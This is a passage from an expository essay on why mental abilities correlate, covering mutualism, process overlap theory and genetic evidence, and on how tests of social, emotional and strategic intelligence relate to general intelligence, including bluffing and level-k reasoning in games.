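The part before the plus sign describes growth in isolation, which is fast at first and stops when xᵢ reaches Kᵢ. The part after it adds the help from other abilities, in proportion to how far they have developed. Growth stops when the two parts cancel out, at

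xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

In the main simulation, 1,000 people each have 16 abilities. Every M is 0.05, and the limits K average 3 and are unrelated to one another. Because the other fifteen abilities raise each one, the average ability levels off at 12 instead of 3 (3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12). The abilities then correlate at about 0.5, and a single factor fits them well.

This happens because, for these values, the final level of each ability in the equation is proportional to its own limit plus one fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. All of a person's abilities therefore share a component, but it is a sum of unrelated parts, which may be high in one person because of memory and in another because of language. The model can also produce broad abilities. When van der Maas and colleagues set M to 0.08 within groups of four abilities and 0.02 between groups, they found four factors with a general factor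 above them.

The best evidence for mutualism comes from following people over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) covered 785 adolescents and young adults. Those who started with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted these gains better than either a g model or a model in which people use reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the result in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

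Such gains may be a statistical artefact. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, re-examined a study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren which had reported that reasoning and associative learning (the ability to link pieces of information) improve each other. They simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. The type of model used in the original study showed associative learning helping later reasoning, but the reverse effect was not statistically significant. When they ran this model backwards in time, the effects stayed positive, although a genuine effect should change sign. Another standard model showed no effect in either direction, and one that allowed no direct effects at all fitted the data very well. The same researchers had earlier criticised the 2017 study on similar grounds.

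This shows that the Chinese data can be explained without mutualism, but it doesn't rule mutualism out. With only 160 children, a modest real effect could easily appear in one model and vanish in another. The replication in young children also gives mutualism some support, since its results held up under alternative versions of the model. Even so, an experiment that trained one ability and measured the other would be more convincing than any of these studies.

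Mutualism also predicts that the general factor should strengthen during childhood, because abilities in the simulations start out unrelated and become correlated as they develop. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged from 2½ to 90. The factor's strength rose only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of tests each age group took. Most of a child's mental development happens after age 2½, which weakens the possible reply that abilities had already been helping each other before then.

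### Executive processes as bottlenecks

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. Like Thomson, they assume that tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, but they add that executive processes overlap most. These processes keep attention on a goal, block out distractions and organise complex activity. Verbal and spatial tests need different specific skills, but both need executive processes.

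The executive processes also work differently from Thomson's bonds, whose strengths simply add up. In process overlap theory, a person must meet the demands of each domain separately. Conway and colleagues give a formula that, in slightly simplified notation, reads

probability of solving an item = product over domains of 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s, for each domain, is the sum of a × (θ − b) over the processes that the item needs. Here θ is the person's strength on a process, b is how difficult the item is in that domain, and a is how sharply the item separates strong people from weak ones. Within a domain, strength on one process can make up for weakness on another. Between domains it cannot, because the probabilities multiply.

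Suppose a person must pass both an executive part and a spatial part to solve a test item. Someone who passes the executive part 30% of the time will solve at most 30% of such items, however good their spatial skills are. If their chance of passing the spatial part rises from 50% to 90%, their overall success rises from 15% to 27%. For someone who passes the executive part 95% of the time, the same spatial improvement raises success from 48% to 86%. Weak executive processes therefore lower people's scores on every kind of test, while differences among people with strong executive processes depend mainly on specific skills. This would explain Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

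Kovacs and Conway (2019) point to other findings that fit. Repeating digits backwards needs more mental control than repeating them forwards, and it has a higher loading on g. How well people remember the last words of sentences while reading them predicts intelligence better than how well they simply remember a list of words. People's worst performance on a task predicts g better than their best does, as one would expect if g reflected failures of attention. Kovacs and Conway conclude that g is an index of performance and not its cause.

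If the theory is right, direct measures of executive processes should predict reasoning. Frischkorn and von Bastian tested this with data from 237 young adults, who had completed four reasoning tests and four tasks for each of three executive processes: ignoring distracting information, switching between tasks and clearing outdated information from memory. They used a statistical model to separate the executive part of each task from general speed. The executive parts had small and inconsistent correlations with reasoning, none larger than 0.22. General speed predicted reasoning better, which gives some support to the idea of a common cause.

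Conway and colleagues acknowledge that the theory treats the executive system as a black box, and they attribute part of the problem to attention tasks that measure individual differences poorly. This reply is only partly convincing, because the statistical model in Frischkorn and von Bastian's study removes much of that noise. A better reply is that most of the study's participants were well educated, and the theory predicts that bottlenecks will matter least among able people. But if executive processes are defined as whatever tests share, they are no better specified than Thomson's bonds.

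### The genetic evidence

The same genetic variants could affect many different tests without acting through a single general ability. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, looked for such variants using seven tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Between 11,263 and 331,679 people took each test. They estimated genetic correlations, which measure how far the variants associated with higher scores on one test are also associated with higher scores on another.

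All the genetic correlations were positive, with an average of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the test scores. The scores correlated less partly because they include measurement error, which isn't genetic. A single genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average. The share was 95% for a test of switching between numbers and letters in sequence, and 9% for reaction time. In a separate Scottish sample of 6,950 people who took four other tests, the average genetic correlation was 0.52.

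These results make it hard to attribute the positive manifold entirely to schooling or other differences in upbringing. The 9% for reaction time is also difficult to reconcile with the view that g is simple mental speed, regardless of what Frischkorn and von Bastian found with more demanding tasks.

But the results don't show that the shared variants act through a common cause, and de la Fuente and colleagues say their findings can't determine what causes the positive manifold. In Thomson's model, a variant that strengthens one process improves every test that uses it. In process overlap theory, variants that affect executive processes would do the same, and the test with the 95% share is an executive one. Mutualism can produce genetic correlations even if each variant directly affects only one ability. If the limits K in the 16-ability simulation were equally heritable and had no variants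 in common, mutual reinforcement would still produce a genetic correlation of about 0.5 between any two abilities.

Evidence from individual stretches of DNA is more informative, though not decisive. A variant that acts through a common factor should affect the seven tests in proportion to their loadings on that factor. De la Fuente and colleagues found 30 regions associated with the genetic factor, and only three clearly departed from this pattern, which is what we would expect from a common cause. But each variant has a tiny effect, so the study could have missed other departures.

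Shalizi had argued earlier that the heritability of g does not show whether g is a real cause of test scores. Height and the level of fat in the blood are both heritable, so their sum is heritable too, even though it is meaningless. The genetic correlations between tests are stronger evidence than heritability, because traits can both be heritable, as height and blood fat are, without sharing any genetic variants. These correlations show that the tests have genetic influences in common, but not how those influences affect test scores.

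### Predictions for bluffing

The explanations begin to differ in practice when a researcher adds an ability that the usual batteries leave out.

| Explanation | Bluffing should correlate with other abilities if | It should correlate weakly or not at all if |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | the general property affects how well people bluff | differences in bluffing come mostly from elsewhere, such as experience at cards |
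| Sampling | bluffing uses many of the processes that other tests use | bluffing relies mostly on processes of its own |
| Mutualism | bluffing and other abilities helped each other develop | bluffing developed separately, or competed with them for practice time |
| Process overlap | bluffing makes heavy demands on executive processes | its executive demands are light, or everyone tested can easily meet them |

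The common-cause explanation makes the firmest prediction. If g plays a part in all intelligent activity, bluffing must have a g loading above zero. With a loading of 0.3, it would correlate at 0.19 with each of the five tests in the earlier example. If scores on a reliable bluffing game had zero correlation with those tests in a varied group of people, that would count against this version of g, unless psychologists then decided that bluffing was not a mental ability.

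In sampling theory, the correlation can take any value from zero upwards. If bluffing used 400 processes and shared 40 of them with another 400-process test, the two would correlate at 0.1. The correlation also depends on which tests a researcher compares bluffing with. The economics blog Noahpinion (2013) describes a hypothetical mind with two unrelated abilities, where nearly every test uses both. A pure test of one ability would not correlate with a pure test of the other, but each would correlate with all the mixed tests, at up to 0.71 if the mix is equal. A researcher would need many pure tests of each ability to notice that there were two. Bluffing might likewise correlate with most tests in a battery and still be unrelated to some, such as mental rotation.

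Under mutualism, how strongly bluffing correlates with other abilities depends on how much they helped it develop. Suppose bluffing joins the 16 abilities in the simulation, with a limit of its own that varies as much as theirs. If each of them helps it as much as they help one another, it correlates with them at about 0.46, even if it gives no help in return. If they help it a tenth as much, the correlation is only 0.06. With no help in either direction, it is zero, although the other 16 still correlate at 0.5. We can therefore infer little from a strong general factor among existing tests about an ability that people develop in a different setting. The same uncertainty applies to AI models, whose benchmark scores might correlate because of a shared architecture or merely because of shared training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats the first explanation as closer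 to Spearman's view.

According to process overlap theory, how strongly mental tests correlate depends on who takes them. Someone bluffing in a card game, for example, has to keep both the real hand and the pretended one in mind, and suppress any reaction that would reveal the bluff. People with weak executive processes should find this hard and do badly on other tests too. Among people who find it easy, success should depend on more specific skills, such as reading the other player's face. A researcher who tested only strong reasoners might therefore find almost no correlation between reasoning and bluffing, even if there was a clear one in the general population.

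## Tests of social and emotional intelligence

The explanations of the positive manifold allow a wide range of correlations between social skill and other abilities, so only testing people can narrow the range. Psychologists have been trying to measure social skill since the 1920s, and their results depend heavily on how they write and score the tests.

### Thorndike's proposal and the George Washington test

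In the magazine article *Intelligence and Its Uses*, the American psychologist Edward L. Thorndike (1920) defined social intelligence as the ability "to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls". He set it beside mechanical intelligence, for handling things, and abstract intelligence, for handling ideas and symbols. He accepted that people who are strong in one are usually above average in the others, but thought the correlation far from perfect. He wrote that the best mechanic in a factory might fail as a foreman, and that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man. His definition therefore includes getting people to do things, even without good intentions.

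David Wechsler, who designed the best-known adult intelligence scale, disagreed with Thorndike. *Reflections and New Perspectives on Face Cognition as a Specific Socio-Cognitive Ability* (Meyer, Sommer and Hildebrandt, 2021) quotes his view that "social intelligence is just general intelligence applied to social situations". If Wechsler was right, a good social test should correlate with an intelligence test about as highly as two intelligence tests correlate with each other. Thorndike's view implies that social tests should correlate more highly with one another than with tests of abstract reasoning.

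Thorndike warned that convenient tests of social intelligence would be hard to devise. A child might look at photographs of faces and point to the worried lady, but Thorndike doubted that pictures could replace real people. He wrote that social intelligence appears in the nursery, the barracks and the salesroom, where there are people to respond to and time to adapt.

Psychologists at George Washington University produced a paper test of social intelligence in 1926. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, describe a later version with five parts. People choose the best solution to a social problem, remember names and faces, answer true-or-false questions about human behaviour, identify the mental state behind a statement, and pick the best ending for a joke. The test was popular enough that Scientific American's *Are You Socially Intelligent?* could analyse the scores of 7,000 people.

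In 1928 Thelma Hunt reported that scores on the test correlated at 0.54 with scores on an early IQ scale, which is high for a noisy test. If the social test had a reliability of 0.63, the average Bryan and Mayer later found for tests of social intelligence, and the IQ scale had a reliability of 0.9, Spearman's formula gives a true correlation of about 0.72. In 1936 Robert L. Thorndike, Edward's son, found in a factor analysis that the parts of the social test loaded on the same general factor as the parts of the IQ scale. A year later he and Saul Stein concluded that the test relied so much on words and ideas that differences in abstract intelligence swamped any differences in social intelligence.

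By 1960 Lee Cronbach, a leading authority on testing, had concluded from the many attempts to measure social intelligence that "this line of approach is fruitless" (quoted in Bryan and Mayer). In *History, Her Story*, the organisational psychologist Frank Landy describes the research of those decades as a largely mindless search for anything that correlated with a popular but ill-conceived test.

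Cronbach judged the George Washington test fairly, but his verdict doesn't settle the dispute between Thorndike and Wechsler, because the test's written questions partly measured verbal ability. J. P. Guilford's research group therefore tried to make tests that used few words. Maureen O'Sullivan and Richard de Mille built 23 tests from photographs, sounds, cartoons and drawings. In one, people look at three facial expressions and choose a fourth that belongs with them.

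O'Sullivan and Guilford found that their published tests did not correlate substantially with general intellectual ability, and O'Sullivan recalls that in 1970 Cronbach accepted at least one of their factors as clearly unique. But according to Weis and Süß, Riggio and colleagues found in 1991 that four of these tests loaded on the same factor as a vocabulary test and had correlations close to zero with self-reported social skills. Using pictures had therefore not been enough to make the tests measure social ability.

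### Who decides the right answer?

Tests of social and emotional intelligence are much harder to score than arithmetic tests because it is less clear what counts as the right answer. For example, a test may ask how a woman in a photograph feels, or what a man should say to an angry colleague.

One solution is consensus scoring, which gives more credit for more popular answers. Suppose 60% of people think a woman looks friendly and 25% think she looks contemptuous, and she did in fact feel contempt. A perceptive judge who answers "contemptuous" scores 0.25, while a typical judge who answers "friendly" scores 0.60. Someone who always gives the most popular answer gets the highest possible total, so the test can't identify anyone who understands emotions better than the majority. The problem is smaller on easy questions, where the majority is right, but those questions don't separate good judges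 from excellent ones either.

Test designers can use a panel of experts instead. If 81% of the experts choose an answer, a person who gives the same answer scores 0.81. The best-known test of emotional intelligence, the MSCEIT, originally had both a consensus key and an expert key. *Emotional intelligence and academic performance in first and final year medical students* reports that the consensus key was based on 5,000 members of the public and the expert key on 21 specialists. The choice of key makes little difference to the ranking of test takers. *Trait and Ability Emotional Intelligence and Its Impact on Sports Performance* reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the two kinds of score on the German version. The public may be mostly right about emotions, or the experts may simply share the public's beliefs, in which case the agreement is no evidence that either key is correct.

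A third method is to ask the woman in the photograph, though she may be unusual or a poor judge of her own feelings, and many questions aren't about a particular person. Designers can also derive the answers from a theory of emotion. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding uses a theory about which situations produce which emotions. This gives every answer a stated reason, but any mistake in the theory becomes a mistake in the test.

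The most objective test questions are about recorded facts. Robert Sternberg and his colleagues showed people photographs of pairs and asked which pairs were couples and which were strangers. Other photographs showed a boss and a subordinate, and people had to say which was the boss. Barnes and Sternberg found in 1989 that scores on such tasks were related to self-reported social competence but not significantly to academic intelligence, although an earlier study by Sternberg and Smith had not shown this as clearly. Such facts cover only a small part of social life. For example, there is no recorded right answer for how to reply to an angry colleague, because whether a reply works depends on the colleague.

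Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000), in *Social Intelligence*, describe their 1987 proposal to define social intelligence differently, as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world. Much of that knowledge is specific to a culture. An answer that is polite in one country may be rude in another, so a test taker may score low because they grew up somewhere else.

The scoring key can also change a test's correlation with intelligence. If intelligent people correctly read expressions that most people misread, consensus scoring penalises them and lowers the correlation. A key written by academics could raise the correlation by rewarding people who reason about emotions as academics do.

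### Emotional intelligence and the MSCEIT

Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed in 1990 that some people reason better about emotions than others, and that this ability is a form of intelligence. Five years later, Daniel Goleman's bestseller *Emotional Intelligence* made the phrase famous but used it much more loosely. Joseph and Newman's *Emotional Intelligence* (2015) distinguishes the ability Salovey and Mayer described from "mixed" emotional intelligence. The mixed kind combines personality traits, emotional skills and opinions of oneself, and researchers measure it with questionnaires that, unlike tests of the ability, have no right or wrong answers.

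Mayer and Salovey's ability model has four branches: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them, and managing them in oneself and others. The MSCEIT (Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test) has 141 questions and two kinds of task for each branch. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* describes tasks in which people identify the emotions in faces and abstract pictures, judge which moods suit which kinds of thinking, and work out how emotions blend and change. Another task involves comparing emotions with colours, light and temperature. Critics quoted by Joseph and Newman doubt that this skill has much to do with emotional intelligence, and they point out that the test doesn't measure how well people express emotions or control their own.

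In *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) tested whether emotional intelligence belongs with the other broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy. They gave 688 college students six emotional tests, two each for perception, understanding and management, and fifteen conventional tests, three each for fluid reasoning, crystallised ability, quantitative reasoning, visual processing and retrieval from memory. A hierarchical model with emotional intelligence as one of the broad abilities fitted adequately. Emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on g, so g accounts for 64% of the variance in the emotional factor. A model with eight correlated factors and no g also fitted, so the data don't establish that the abilities form a hierarchy.

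*A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) examined whether the result was specific to the MSCEIT by giving 830 people different, freely available tests online. These used ten photographs from the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test and short scenarios about understanding and managing emotions. Emotional intelligence again fitted as a broad ability, and its loading on g was 0.70, compared with 0.74 for fluid reasoning.

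The replication is reassuring about the emotional tests but provides less evidence about g, because Evans and colleagues used only one fluid test and one verbal test. To get the model to work, they had to fix the variance specific to the verbal factor at zero, which makes that factor identical to g. Their 0.70 is therefore in effect the correlation between emotional intelligence and verbal reasoning. MacCann and colleagues estimated g from a much broader set of conventional tests.

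### Objections and a revised test

*Why emotional intelligence is an invalid concept* (Locke, 2005) argued that emotional intelligence isn't a form of intelligence and that its definition had become too broad to mean anything. *Some historical and scientific issues related to research on emotional intelligence* (Landy, 2005) objected that much of the evidence linking emotional intelligence to success at work was in companies' private databases, where other researchers could not check it.

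Ashkanasy and Daus, in *Rumors of the Death of Emotional Intelligence in Organizational Behavior*, agreed with much of this as a criticism of Goleman's approach, but said that it did not apply to the ability model. Against Locke's claim that people cannot reason with emotion, they cited a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After damage to a part of the brain associated with emotion, the patient still had a high IQ but could not choose a date for his next appointment. This case suggests that decisions need emotion, but it does not show that people differ in a separate ability to reason about emotions, which factor analysis can help to establish.

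MacCann and colleagues' results answer Locke's first point better, at least for the narrow definition. Evans and colleagues partly answer Landy, since anyone can use their tests. But Landy was right to distrust the claims about work. Joseph and Newman report two meta-analyses in which ability tests of emotional intelligence explained only an extra 0.2% and 0.4% of the variance in job performance beyond personality and general intelligence. In jobs that require managing emotions, the extra share was 1.5%. The mixed questionnaires added 7% and 14%, probably because they include questions about conscientiousness, confidence and how well people think they perform.

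Mayer, Salovey, Caruso and others have since revised the MSCEIT. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) accept that their original scoring might have missed people who were especially good at understanding emotions. For the new version, eight psychologists rated the possible answers to 159 questions, using manuals that summarised the research on each topic. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped questions that had no clear answer. Mayer and colleagues call this veridical (truthful) scoring, though it still relies on expert judgement.

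The final test has 83 questions. In a sample of 3,000 North American adults, its overall reliability was 0.88, although the branch now called "connecting emotions" reached only 0.56. Mayer and colleagues had predicted that a single factor would fit an earlier 107-question version, but it did not. Four factors fitted both versions, and in the final version they correlated with each other at between 0.52 and 0.91. The lowest correlation is below the 0.60 that Mayer and colleagues expect between parts of one broad ability, while the highest means that two of the four branches are almost indistinguishable. A hierarchical model with overall emotional intelligence above the four branches fitted about as well as the four factors alone did, so a total score is still defensible.

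### Theory of mind and the Eyes Test

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The usual test for adults, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, has 36 photographs with four possible descriptions for each.

In 2014, Baker and colleagues combined 77 effect sizes from 3,583 people and found an average correlation of 0.24 between Eyes Test scores and intelligence, with verbal and non-verbal intelligence contributing about equally. If the Eyes Test has a reliability of 0.73 and the intelligence tests have a reliability of 0.9, the true correlation is about 0.30. Some researchers have used the Eyes Test in the mistaken belief that it is independent of intelligence. *Attachment, mentalisation and expressed emotion in carers of people*, a study of carers for people with long-term mental health difficulties, gives this supposed independence as the reason for choosing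 the test.

It is less clear what the test measures. A meta-analysis of 61 studies, covering 8,611 people, found the following average correlations with other kinds of test.

| Eyes Test with | Observed correlation | Corrected for measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion perception | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Other tests of theory of mind | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Vocabulary | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Cognitive empathy (understanding others' feelings) | 0.14 | 0.20 |
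| Affective empathy (sharing others' feelings) | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The researchers concluded that the Eyes Test measures emotion perception more than theory of mind. The difference between the first two rows is modest, but their conclusion makes sense because someone can recognise suspicion in a pair of eyes without knowing what or whom the person suspects. The correlation with vocabulary is also unsurprising, because people must know the words they are choosing between. In *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test*, Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues (2015) found a strong relationship with vocabulary even in a short version they had designed to be more consistent.

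The test's internal structure is poor too. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025) examined nine data sets of 558 to 9,267 people each. Neither of the two theory-based factor models fitted any of the data sets, and a search for a better multi-factor model failed. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a review in which estimates of the test's reliability ranged from 0.17 to 0.96, with 57.9% of them below 0.70. A correlation of 0.24 between this test and intelligence is therefore weak evidence for any claim about theory of mind.

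### The correlations in 87 studies

Bryan and Mayer carried out the broadest comparison of social and emotional tests with other mental tests. They collected 2,322 correlations from 87 studies of 24,627 people, most of them students. They classed social, emotional and personal intelligence as people-centred abilities, and fluid reasoning, visual processing and quantitative knowledge as thing-centred ones. They put vocabulary, reading and long-term memory in a mixed group because these abilities concern both people and things.

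After correction for measurement error, people-centred measures correlated with each other at 0.43 on average, with mixed measures at 0.36 and with thing-centred measures at 0.29. Thing-centred measures correlated with each other at 0.74 and with mixed ones at 0.43. Bryan and Mayer conclude that people-centred abilities form a partly distinct group, as Thorndike would have expected. The averages for particular abilities are less tidy:

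| | Social intelligence | Emotional intelligence | Personal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other measures of the same ability | 0.33 | 0.50 | no data |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.23 | – | 0.70 |
| Vocabulary and comprehension | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Fluid reasoning | 0.30 | 0.29 | no data |
| Visual processing | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Quantitative knowledge | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Short-term memory | 0.38 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

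Social intelligence correlates with emotional intelligence at only 0.23, which is lower than its correlation with fluid reasoning. This weakens the case for grouping them as people-centred abilities. The average correlation within the group is 0.43, but this mainly reflects correlations between tests of the same ability. Of the 1,085 correlations in the average, 621 are between two measures of social intelligence, 440 are between two measures of emotional intelligence, and only 24 are between measures of different people-centred abilities. Tests of the same ability would correlate even if social and emotional intelligence had nothing special in common.

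Those 24 correlations come from few people. The figure of 0.23 is based on 21 correlations and 468 people, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.37. The figure of 0.70 between emotional and personal intelligence is based on three correlations and 352 people. A correlation that high may mean that the two are a single ability, which Bryan and Mayer accept as a possibility.

Bryan and Mayer also tried a factor analysis of six abilities. In one version, emotional intelligence loaded on the general factor at 0.34 and social intelligence at 0.67. These numbers deserve little weight because the correlations came from studies of different people, the researchers had to fill some gaps with averages, and the high loading for social intelligence is largely due to one study in which it correlated with reading at 0.78.

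### How 0.80 and 0.29 can both be right

MacCann and colleagues' loading of 0.80 suggests a much closer connection between emotional and general intelligence than Bryan and Mayer's average of 0.29, mostly because the researchers correlated different things. The 0.80 is the correlation between the emotional factor and g, both of which are inferred from many tests at once. The 0.29 is the average correlation between a single people-centred measure and a single thing-centred one.

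In a hierarchical model, only a chain of factors connects an emotional test with a reasoning test, and every link weakens the correlation. Evans and colleagues report enough detail to follow the chain with real data:

1. Their three kinds of emotional skill loaded on overall emotional intelligence at 0.88 on average.
2. Emotional intelligence loaded on g at 0.70.
3. Fluid reasoning loaded on g at 0.74.
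4. By the product rule, an error-free test of an emotional skill should correlate with an error-free test of fluid reasoning at 0.88 × 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.46.
5. The emotional tests had an average reliability of 0.66 and the reasoning test had a reliability of 0.83. Spearman's formula reduces the expected correlation to 0.46 × √(0.66 × 0.83) = 0.34.

The observed correlations between the three emotional tests and the reasoning test were 0.28, 0.33 and 0.35, an average of 0.32. So the same test data can produce both a loading of 0.70 and a correlation of about 0.3.

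Bryan and Mayer had already corrected for measurement error, so it can't explain why their average is low. But their correction doesn't remove the effect of skills that only one test requires, such as matching emotions to colours. A rough calculation can remove that effect. If emotional tests correlate with each other at 0.50, each has a loading of √0.50 = 0.71 on the factor they share. Thing-centred tests correlate with each other at 0.74, so their loadings are √0.74 = 0.86. The two kinds of test correlate at 0.29, so the underlying factors must correlate at 0.29 / (0.71 × 0.86) = 0.48.

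This is somewhat lower than the figure of about 0.60 that Mayer and colleagues give for emotional intelligence and other broad abilities in factor models. It is also lower than MacCann and colleagues' model would imply. For example, if fluid reasoning loaded on g at 0.75 in their data, it would correlate with emotional intelligence at 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. The remaining gap is between about 0.5 and 0.6, instead of between 0.29 and 0.80.

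The loading of 0.80 shows how closely emotional skill as a whole goes with general intelligence, though it comes from one sample of students, and their emotional tests relied partly on language. For predicting a person's result on one emotional test from one reasoning test, the relevant figure is the correlation of 0.29, which explains only 8% of the variance. Predictions about AI are often of this second kind, since they use one benchmark or index to predict one social skill.

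### A distinct ability or poor tests?

To show that social skill is a separate ability, researchers need several different ways of measuring it that correlate more strongly with each other than with intelligence tests. A low correlation with IQ isn't enough, because random numbers wouldn't correlate with IQ either.

By this standard, the evidence for social intelligence is weak. In Bryan and Mayer's data, social tests correlate with each other at only 0.33, even after correction for measurement error. By the same rough calculation, what these tests have in common correlates with fluid reasoning at about 0.61 and with emotional intelligence at about 0.57. The correlations in the table are therefore low largely because the social tests correlate weakly with each other. The little they share looks no more separate from reasoning than emotional intelligence does.

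In a 1995 study by Wong and colleagues, which Weis and Süß summarise, students took verbal and picture tests of social perception, and observers rated how well they handled a first conversation with someone of the other sex. The researchers used a model that separated social ability from the effects of test format. Social perception still correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (0.67) than with success in the conversation (0.54).

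Behaviour itself looks more distinct from academic intelligence. In 1983, Ford and Tisak rated people's conduct in an interview and found that social measures formed a separate factor. A year later, Frederiksen and colleagues asked people to play a doctor interviewing a patient. Performance had few substantial correlations with academic tests, and some of these were negative. On Wechsler's view, the correlations should be clearly positive. But an interview is one rather special situation, and Weis and Süß found no convincing evidence that people who do well in one would do well in other social situations. Personality and experience also affect how someone behaves in an interview, so a low correlation with IQ doesn't necessarily reflect a separate mental ability.

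Whether social intelligence appears separate from academic intelligence also depends on the type of question. In 1997, Jones and Day showed people ambiguous social scenes and asked for as many interpretations as possible. This skill was separable from academic problem solving, though positively related to it. Knowledge about social situations, tested with questions that had one right answer, was not separable. Tests with a single correct answer are easier to score, but they seem to measure something closer to ordinary intelligence.

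Face recognition is the clearest case of a distinct social ability. In the studies that Meyer and colleagues review, it shares between 3% and 31% of its variance with general cognitive ability (correlations of about 0.17 to 0.56). Face tests have verifiable answers, and scores on different difficult face tasks correlate with each other beyond what general ability explains. When researchers measure speed on several kinds of easy task, the separate face factor disappears. Whether even a well-measured social ability looks distinct can therefore depend on how hard the tasks are.

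The evidence for emotional intelligence as a separate ability is weaker than for face recognition but stronger than for social intelligence. Scores on emotional intelligence tests correlate reasonably well with each other and also substantially with other mental abilities, so emotional intelligence is probably a broad ability with its own content. Poor tests explain the findings on social intelligence at least as well as a separate ability does. Most of the written tests also cover only the first half of Thorndike's definition. Test-takers have to understand others or choose a sensible action from a list, but they don't have to persuade a stranger who can answer back.

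## Intelligence and success against human opponents

Adversarial ability, which some researchers call strategic intelligence, has no established test. The evidence comes from separate tasks in which people play games for money, tell lies or try to spot them, or negotiate a job offer. Each task has its own scoring, and a single contest is usually a worse measure of a person than an ordinary mental test.

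### Why contest scores are noisy

A negotiator's result depends partly on the other negotiator, whereas a vocabulary test contains the same words for everyone. Suppose the result of a bargain depended only on the difference in skill between the two sides, and an experimenter paired people at random. Half of the variance in results would then come from each person's own skill and half from the opponent's. A single bargain would therefore measure one person's skill with a reliability of 0.5, and skill would correlate with the result at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

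Luck lowers the reliability further. If it adds a third more variance than one player's skill does, reliability falls to 0.3. Suppose that intelligence and bargaining skill have a true correlation of 0.5, and that the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9. By Spearman's formula, a researcher should expect to observe

0.5 × √(0.3 × 0.9) = 0.26

Intelligence would then seem to explain 7% of the variance instead of 25%, and a small study could easily miss the relationship. The chance of a statistically significant result would be about even with 55 people and less than one in three with 31.

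Luck and differences between opponents average out over many contests. Ten bargains against ten different people would raise the reliability from 0.3 to 0.81 and the expected correlation from 0.26 to 0.43. Elo ratings in chess also adjust for opponents' strength. A player rated 1600 should score about 76% against opponents rated 1400 but 24% against opponents rated 1800, so a raw score means little unless we know how strong the opponents were.

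Averaging doesn't solve every problem, because the best move against one opponent may be a mistake against another.

### Guessing what others will guess

In a game that economists often use, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. A player who expects the others to reason this far guesses 22, and one more step leads to 15. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and every higher level chooses the best reply to the level just below it. In this game:

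guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

With enough steps the guess approaches 0, which is the Nash equilibrium because if everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by changing their number. But 0 is a poor choice against ordinary players. If the others average 33, the winning number is 22.

Intelligent people seem to reason further. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) describes an experiment by Burnham and colleagues in which people who scored high on a 20-minute test of cognitive ability guessed considerably closer to the equilibrium than low scorers, whose guesses averaged close to 50. This shows a link between intelligence and depth of reasoning, but not necessarily one between intelligence and winning.

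In *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes* (working paper, 2020; published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2022), Fe, Gill and Prowse tested 730 Spanish children aged 5 to 12. The children took Raven's matrices as a test of cognitive ability, and a theory-of-mind test with questions about what characters in short stories believed or wanted. Adjusted for age, the two scores correlated at 0.28.

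The children then played a simpler game. Each child asked for between one and six tokens and received that number. A child who asked for exactly one token fewer than their partner received ten extra tokens. The obvious request is 6, the best reply to it is 5, and the best reply to 5 is 4. The children played five times against random partners from their school, without learning the results.

Children who scored one standard deviation higher on theory of mind were 1.7 percentage points more likely to ask for 5, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on cognitive ability were 1.9 points more likely. Both effects are small, but about 19% of all requests were for 5, so each is a relative increase of around a tenth. The theory of mind effect was not quite significant at the 5% level. It was clearer in a simple comparison of children above and below the median for their age, which showed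 a difference of 5 points.

Success depended on the opponent. Against this group of children, asking for 5 earned 6.8 tokens on average, asking for 6 earned 6.0, and asking for 4 earned 5.9. A child who reasoned two steps ahead therefore did slightly worse than one who didn't reason at all, because too few partners had reasoned one step ahead. Some older children took their partner's ability into account. Among older children, 28% asked for 4 when told that their partner had scored above average on Raven's matrices, compared with 19% when told that the partner had scored below average.

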